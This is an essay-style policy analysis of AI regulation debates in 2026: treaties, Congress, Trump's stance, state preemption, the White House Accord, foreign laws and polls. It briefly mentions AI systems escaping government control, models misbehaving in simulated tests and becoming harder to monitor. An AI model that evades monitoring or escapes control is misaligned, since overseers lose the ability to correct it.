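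The central argument for a treaty between America and China is that neither would gain by building superintelligence first if it would escape any government's control. *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (Greminger, 2026) makes a similar appeal to shared interests. The argument works only if both governments believe the danger is real, and each may suspect the other of pretending to believe it. As a small start, the White House took steps in September towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could help in an emergency but would not limit what either country builds.

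Miotti compares a treaty to nuclear non-proliferation, which many people also thought impossible, and notes that no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The comparison is less encouraging than he suggests, because India, Pakistan and North Korea all tested nuclear weapons after the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. The world has survived those failures so far, but by Miotti's reasoning a single country that built superintelligence could doom everyone.

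Inspections would also be politically difficult. Under the draft that MIRI summarises, an executive council initially made up of the United States and China would have to approve inspections unanimously, so either country could apparently veto an inspection of its own sites. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* favours giving authority over the most dangerous systems to a body with wider legitimacy, with the United Nations working alongside regional organisations and independent assessors. Other countries might consider that fairer, but the United States and China would still have to admit the inspectors.

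### Who should set the pace?

Amodei runs a company that would be subject to the rules he proposes, and some critics think it would benefit from them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to the September essay, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it comes second to his commercial ambitions. Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf argues that Amodei favours regulation only when it gives Anthropic an advantage, for example by requiring competitors to adopt tests that Anthropic already uses. Karpf would rather have the Federal Trade Commission enforce the law aggressively and hold companies liable for the harm their products cause.

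Karpf is particularly sceptical of embedded evaluators. Bank supervisors have influence because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines, whereas evaluators invited by a company have no such backing. He also asks who would pay them. Anthropic was advertising entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and an evaluator who earned a fifth of that for similar work at the next desk would eventually apply for one. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

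This is a good argument for government involvement, but Karpf overstates his case when he writes that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. Amodei had proposed in June that the government should be able to block releases, and in September he called on governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory. In November he wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single company that defected could endanger the public. Making evaluators compulsory would not solve the problem of pay, but a law could solve it by funding them independently and making them wait before joining a company they had evaluated.

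It is also hard to tell whether Anthropic would profit from its own proposals. Delaying a model costs money, but rules that slow every company could protect whichever one is ahead. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the November essay. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently did not expect the plan to ruin the company. The objection that a proposal serves its author's commercial interests hardly applies to ControlAI or MIRI, which do not sell AI.

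People who want faster development have commercial interests too. Parekh reports that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX, Google DeepMind and Microsoft supported Amodei's September plan within hours, but Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, dissented. Nvidia sells the chips that companies use to train models, so it would probably lose sales if they trained fewer of them. In a January 2026 interview on the podcast *No Priors*, Huang had argued that constant talk of catastrophe discourages the investment that would make AI safer and more useful. Like LeCun, he expects safety to come from building better systems. This view has some support, because Anthropic's newer models misbehaved less often than Mythos 5 in simulated tests. But AISI found that more advanced models were also becoming harder to monitor, so faster progress does not reliably bring better oversight.

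Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes giving the decision to a citizens' assembly that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent of companies and national governments. Its members would have no shares to protect or election to win, and they could weigh the benefits of AI against its risks on behalf of the people who would live with both. Governments would still have to enforce the pace the assembly chose, because it would have no inspectors or courts of its own.

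## How do policymakers divide over the two kinds of regulation?

Politicians are deciding how to regulate chatbots, hiring software and fake images, and also how fast AI should advance. Officials may want stronger product rules, rules on developing advanced AI, both or neither. Their party doesn't reliably predict which they want. Democrats generally want more regulation than Republicans, but Touchberry (2026), in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, found lawmakers "all over the map" even within their own parties.

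### The four combinations

Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, wants both kinds of regulation. In September 2025 he and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, proposed the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue over defective AI products. He and another Democrat, Richard Blumenthal, also have a bill that would require the Energy Department to test advanced AI and assess risks such as loss of control. In mid-September 2026 Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote on that bill, telling congressional leaders that "industry-led evaluations are not enough", as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

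Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat running to lead his party in the Senate, took much the same position in November. He wants independent evaluation of the leading AI companies to be mandatory and developers to be liable for their products (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*).

France, Germany and Italy gave the clearest official statement of LeCun's view in November 2023, during the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. Reuters reported that they had agreed on a joint paper opposing binding rules for general-purpose models. They argued that the Act should regulate applications of AI rather than the technology itself, and that developers should regulate themselves through codes of conduct. France and Germany each had a promising developer to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively. Despite their objections, the final Act included duties for general-purpose models, and all three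 governments voted for it in May 2024.

Britain's government took the opposite view in July 2024. In the King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned laws, it promised requirements for companies developing the most powerful models but left the use of AI mainly to existing regulators. A year later it had not introduced a bill. In the United States, Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, comes close to this position. The draft law he published with the Democrat Lori Trahan in June 2026 would put duties on frontier developers and leave most rules about the use of AI to the states.

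President Trump and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, want neither kind of law at present. In May 2025, however, Trump signed a law that restricts one use of AI. The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI.

| | Wants rules on advanced development | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Wants stronger product rules** | Hawley (September 2025 and September 2026); Van Hollen (November 2026) | France, Germany and Italy (November 2023) |
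| **Does not** | Britain (July 2024); Obernolte (June 2026) | Trump and Johnson (September 2026) |

In Washington in autumn 2026, the best-known opponents of development rules were not asking for new product rules either. Few prominent people there therefore defended LeCun's combination of supporting product rules and opposing development rules, although many people shared his dislike of restrictions on research.

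### Trump, Sacks and the September warnings

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for slower frontier development, and current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their companies' technology could threaten human existence. In social media posts on 14 September, Trump called the warnings a "sick conspiracy" and accused Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel" (Edelson, 2026, *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions*). He said people were attacking AI only because the United States was leading in it.

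Trump opposes AI legislation, which would limit a president's discretion as well as a company's, but he does not object to government power over AI companies. He wrote that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory powers over them, and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. His administration had used its powers in June to make Anthropic withdraw two models for more than two weeks. No American law on frontier AI gives officials such direct control.

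David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, spoke at a conference in Washington two days later. White reports in *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers* that Sacks called the prediction of human extinction a hoax and said existing regulations already hold companies responsible for harmful tools. He did not rule out federal rules, but wanted them to make sense. Sacks is right about many products, but his argument is weaker for AI development, which product liability law does not cover.

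Johnson would leave the pace of development to the companies. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quotes him: "If they want to slow it down, they should." Vice President JD Vance gave developers similar advice: "If you're building Frankenstein, stop." Johnson opposed a moratorium because he thought America would lose its edge over China.

But a company that stops alone loses customers to competitors that carry on. Every developer might want the whole industry to slow down and still keep up its own pace, and competition law limits what developers can agree among themselves. Johnson accepts this reasoning for countries but doesn't apply it to companies. He thinks the United States would lose if it slowed down and China did not.

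### What Thune wants

John Thune, the Republican Senate majority leader, thinks Congress "has a job to do". *Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) reports that on 14 September he said guardrails on frontier models made sense to him and that he wanted to be sure "the more advanced threats can be mitigated". He also asked for a "light touch", partly because of competition with China. His comments focus on frontier models, so they give little indication of whether he wants stronger rules for ordinary products.

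Nine days later, Thune said in an interview that the threats were real but that some people were "doing a lot of fear mongering". Kight (2026) reported in *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails* that Thune had spoken to Trump privately and believed the president was "not really dug in" against guardrails. Thune thought Trump would rather have companies work out how to secure their systems than have Congress tell them.

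Thune, a Republican, has been working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a bill that would require companies to report serious risks from frontier models and plan how to deal with them. Thune says Democrats have two main objections. First, the bill would let developers choose whether to have their models tested before deployment, and Democrats want testing to be compulsory. Second, Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, wants the Trump administration's Commerce Department to have the power to write rules, which Thune fears would give the executive too much power.

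The dispute over testing matters more for controlling future systems, because if testing is optional, the developers most likely to decline are those that expect bad results. The negotiators had evidently not settled in September whether testing would be required. White reported on September 17 that the draft might require companies to get government approval before launching certain models, but on September 23 Thune described testing as voluntary.

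Congress passed no AI regulation before the midterm elections, in which Democrats won control of both chambers from January 2027. Democrats disagree about how to use that control. On 19 November, Senator John Hickenlooper asked the candidates for Democratic leader for a plan they could start on their first day. In his letter (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026), he called for outside evaluation of AI, help for open-source innovation, and a special Senate committee, and asked Congress to "consider banning" recursive self-improvement. Hakeem Jeffries, the party's leader in the House, has called for slower development, but has also cited Trahan's much milder bill as an example of Democrats' work on AI.

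Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold as many as 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. A law on frontier AI will therefore need Republican votes, and probably Trump's signature.

### Republican distrust of AI companies

Many Republicans distrust AI companies, but they draw different conclusions from that distrust. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". He took their request as a sign that something was wrong with it. Hawley also distrusts the companies, but he concludes that the government should test their models itself.

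Senator Thom Tillis, who is retiring, takes a position between them. He rejected Trump's claim that the danger is a hoax, but wanted the industry to work out how to regulate itself first. Congress could then write some of those rules into law and punish companies that broke them.

Conservative groups outside Congress are divided as well. On 16 September the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, joined Public Citizen, Consumer Reports and others in a letter to the Senate, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). They asked for compulsory independent audits and for binding safety standards set by the government, "not AI companies". They also wanted outsiders to examine models before companies deployed them internally, which is a rule on development in the strict sense.

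### The dispute over state laws

Congress can override, or "preempt", state laws. The argument for preempting state AI laws is strongest for rules on development, because a developer trains a model once and offers it in every state. A single strict state could in effect set the rules for the whole country, and two states could impose conflicting duties on the same training run. But there is no general federal law on frontier AI, so preempting state laws without passing one would leave little regulation in their place.

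In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. Republican leaders tried again to block state AI laws that November, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). They hoped to put the measure in the annual defence bill but dropped it after a backlash. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* quotes Senate Majority Leader John Thune calling it "controversial" and saying that both sides were "kind of dug in".

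Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The privacy group EPIC has since contested every federal attempt to override the states, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

The administration has also pressured individual legislators. In Utah, the Republican Doug Fiefia introduced a frontier AI bill in 2026. The White House called it "unfixable" in a letter, and it died in the state Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia then defeated a sitting state senator and won a Senate seat. Two Republican governors, Ron DeSantis of Florida and Spencer Cox of Utah, are also pursuing state rules, according to The Week's *Could regulations reduce the risk from Artificial Intelligence?*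 (2026).

Obernolte and Trahan proposed a compromise in their June draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026). Large frontier developers would have to publish safety frameworks and say whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. In return, Congress would override state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) explains that states could still regulate how people use and deploy AI. California could probably keep its companion chatbot law but not SB 53, its law on frontier models. Trahan's office said that a Californian law requiring companies to summarise their training data would also be overridden, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. By September, Obernolte and Trahan were promoting a later bill,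 the FRONTIER Act.

The draft would let states regulate products but let only the federal government regulate development, which is almost the same distinction LeCun draws between products and research. But LeCun wants nobody to regulate research, while Trahan regards the bill as "just the start" of federal rules.

Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that overrode state laws. LawAI reports that the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model persuaded Trahan to support one. Groups representing industry, civil society and labour all opposed the draft. Cantwell has said she opposes overriding state laws if the federal standard is too weak. The organisations that wrote to the Senate in September wanted a federal minimum that states could exceed.

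Three years is a long time in AI. Three years before the draft appeared, GPT-4 had been out for less than three months. If the federal duties proved too weak, states could not strengthen them until the period ended, and Congress would have to pass a second law when it has struggled to pass a first.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, two weeks after calling the warnings a conspiracy, Trump hosted the heads of AI companies at the White House and published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. The title is misleading because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The accord sets no special conditions for AI that far exceeds human ability.

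In the one-page accord, the companies accept "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called it "morally binding", which means the accord has no penalty for companies that break it. Amodei signed but called it only "a start". Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

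The commitments had no dates at first, but on 3 December the White House announced a timetable, which Stan (2026) sets out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. SpaceX appears in place of xAI, which it owns.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a plan with dates for technical safeguards |
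| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those safeguards, and try to convene independent board members to check that the company is complying |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet the December commitment just by signing a contract. Each company also hires its own auditor, which creates the conflict of interest that Karpf saw in evaluators who depend on the companies they examine.

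Still, the accord has practical value. An outside auditor might have noticed the warning signs that OpenAI's staff missed in May. Public promises can also become indirectly enforceable. California accuses OpenAI of deceiving the public about its safeguards, and a company that announced an audit but never held one might face a similar claim.

These pledges cover how companies run themselves rather than particular products. So although the administration opposes laws on frontier development, the pledges it has obtained apply mainly to development. It may go further, since Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make them binding.

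Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force that agreed the deadlines. Two weeks before the accord, Trahan had said that responsibility for AI safety belonged in the Commerce Department, "out in the open where the public can see it".

### Governments outside the United States

The European Union has both kinds of rule but is relaxing those for products. In July 2026 it amended the AI Act to postpone the high-risk rules for uses such as hiring and medical devices, but kept the duties for general-purpose models. For the next year, Europe will in some respects regulate the developer of a powerful model more strictly than a company that uses AI to reject job applicants. European governments are still interested in regulating products, since the same amendments banned AI that makes intimate images of people without their consent.

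South Korea's AI Basic Act contains both kinds of rule. The National Assembly passed it in December 2024 by 260 votes to 1, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The act places duties on companies for "high-impact" uses of AI, such as in medical devices, hiring and loans. Developers of systems trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the same threshold as in California, have separate duties to assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and to prepare for safety incidents.

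The maximum fine under the Korean law is only 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government said it would not impose fines for at least the first year. The law also defines developers as businesses that both develop and provide AI, so it probably does not cover a model that a company does not provide to others.

International agreements are weaker still. On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's report *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026).

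The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Without the United States and China, the two leading countries in AI, the signatories cannot do much about the race between those two. Shared alerts could still be useful. Anthropic found its own break-ins after OpenAI's became public, and an early warning from one developer could prompt others to check their records sooner. The call is a small step away from France's position in 2023, when it wanted to leave the testing of general-purpose models to developers.

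Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026). The timetable is very ambitious. The EU took more than three years to turn its proposed AI Act into law, although its members already shared a parliament and a court. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor would have to lead most of the negotiations. The American government is also likely to resist, since Vance said in September that he opposed a "one-world governance structure" for AI.

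### Is support for regulation a sign of regulatory capture?

Since 2023, LeCun has accused leading AI companies of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that favour established firms. In October 2025, Sacks wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed the company for state laws that he said were harming start-ups.

Sacks's charge is hard to reconcile with Trump's. Trump wrote that strong regulation could bankrupt the companies asking for it, whereas Sacks thinks it would help at least one of them, Anthropic. Both could be right only if the rules ruined most companies but spared Anthropic.

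The charge of regulatory capture can be tested by checking who would pay for the rules that companies have requested. A company that wanted to capture its regulator would ask for rules that cost its competitors more than itself.

| Companies | What they asked for | Who would bear the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Compulsory tests, outside evaluators and waiting periods for frontier developers; tighter limits on chip exports | Anthropic and other frontier developers; publishers of capable open models; Nvidia and Chinese developers |
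| OpenAI, March 2025 | Federal protection from state AI laws, in return for voluntary cooperation | People whom those laws would have protected |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Compulsory monitoring of frontier training in California | OpenAI and other frontier developers |
| Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others, July 2026 | Freedom to publish model weights | Victims, if someone misuses a published model |

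Anthropic's requests fit the charge in some ways. It already has outside evaluators and a waiting period, so a law requiring them would burden it less than it would burden a competitor that has neither. Tests before release would also be a greater burden for developers of open models, because they can't fix the weights after publishing them, and Anthropic doesn't sell open models. A rule that slows every company would also help whichever one is ahead.

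Other evidence suggests otherwise. In June, Amodei proposed that the government should be able to block dangerous models. Days later, the government forced his own company to withdraw two models, yet in November he asked for it to have an even broader power. Hawley and the organisations that wrote to the Senate, none of whom sell AI models, also want compulsory evaluation.

Sacks's complaint centres on small companies, and the effect on them depends on how legislators write the rules. Suppose compliance costs $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company earning $20 billion but 10% for one earning $200 million, so the rule would favour the larger company. The revenue threshold in SB 53 avoids most of this disadvantage to smaller companies. Sacks's criticism would be much more justified for a law without such a threshold.

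Companies also spend money to prevent regulation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who oppose strict AI laws. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in February 2026. Officials may have financial interests too. The Week notes that Trump's family business has invested heavily in AI.

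Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the midterms, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). Investors seem to have expected regulation, or something else Democrats might do, to hurt the industry. The losses are only weak evidence against the charge, because they covered far more companies than Anthropic, and investors may have been worried about data centres or taxes.

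The evidence for regulatory capture is therefore mixed, and it supports examining particular rules more than rejecting regulation. A rule can protect the public and also suit the company that proposed it. Legislators can reduce the risk of capture by having officials write the tests instead of adopting one company's, and by exempting small firms that pose little danger. The White House Accord deserves the same scrutiny, since its signatories will choose their own auditors and set their own minimum standards.

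### What the public wants

In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 64% of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while only 8% thought development was too slow. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026) compared five surveys, including a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

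These results suggest that Trump disagrees with many of his own voters about the pace of AI, but they do not show that those voters want Congress to act. A Republican who thinks AI is moving too fast could still agree with Trump that a strong president is the best safeguard.

Neither question separates rules on products from rules on development. Someone who says AI is moving too fast may be thinking of chatbots in schools, lost jobs or new data centres rather than training runs. The Quinnipiac question is closer to the dispute over future systems, but "somewhat concerned" could describe a person who wants a ban on superintelligence or one who rarely thinks about it. Neither question mentions possible downsides of regulation, such as slower medical research or a smaller lead over China, and support for a policy often falls when a pollster mentions them.

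The polls also do not measure how much people care about AI compared with other issues. According to Smith, AI was rarely the main issue in the midterm campaign. Pollsters would learn more by asking separately whether a company should need approval to sell an AI system for a risky use and whether it should need approval to train a more powerful one.
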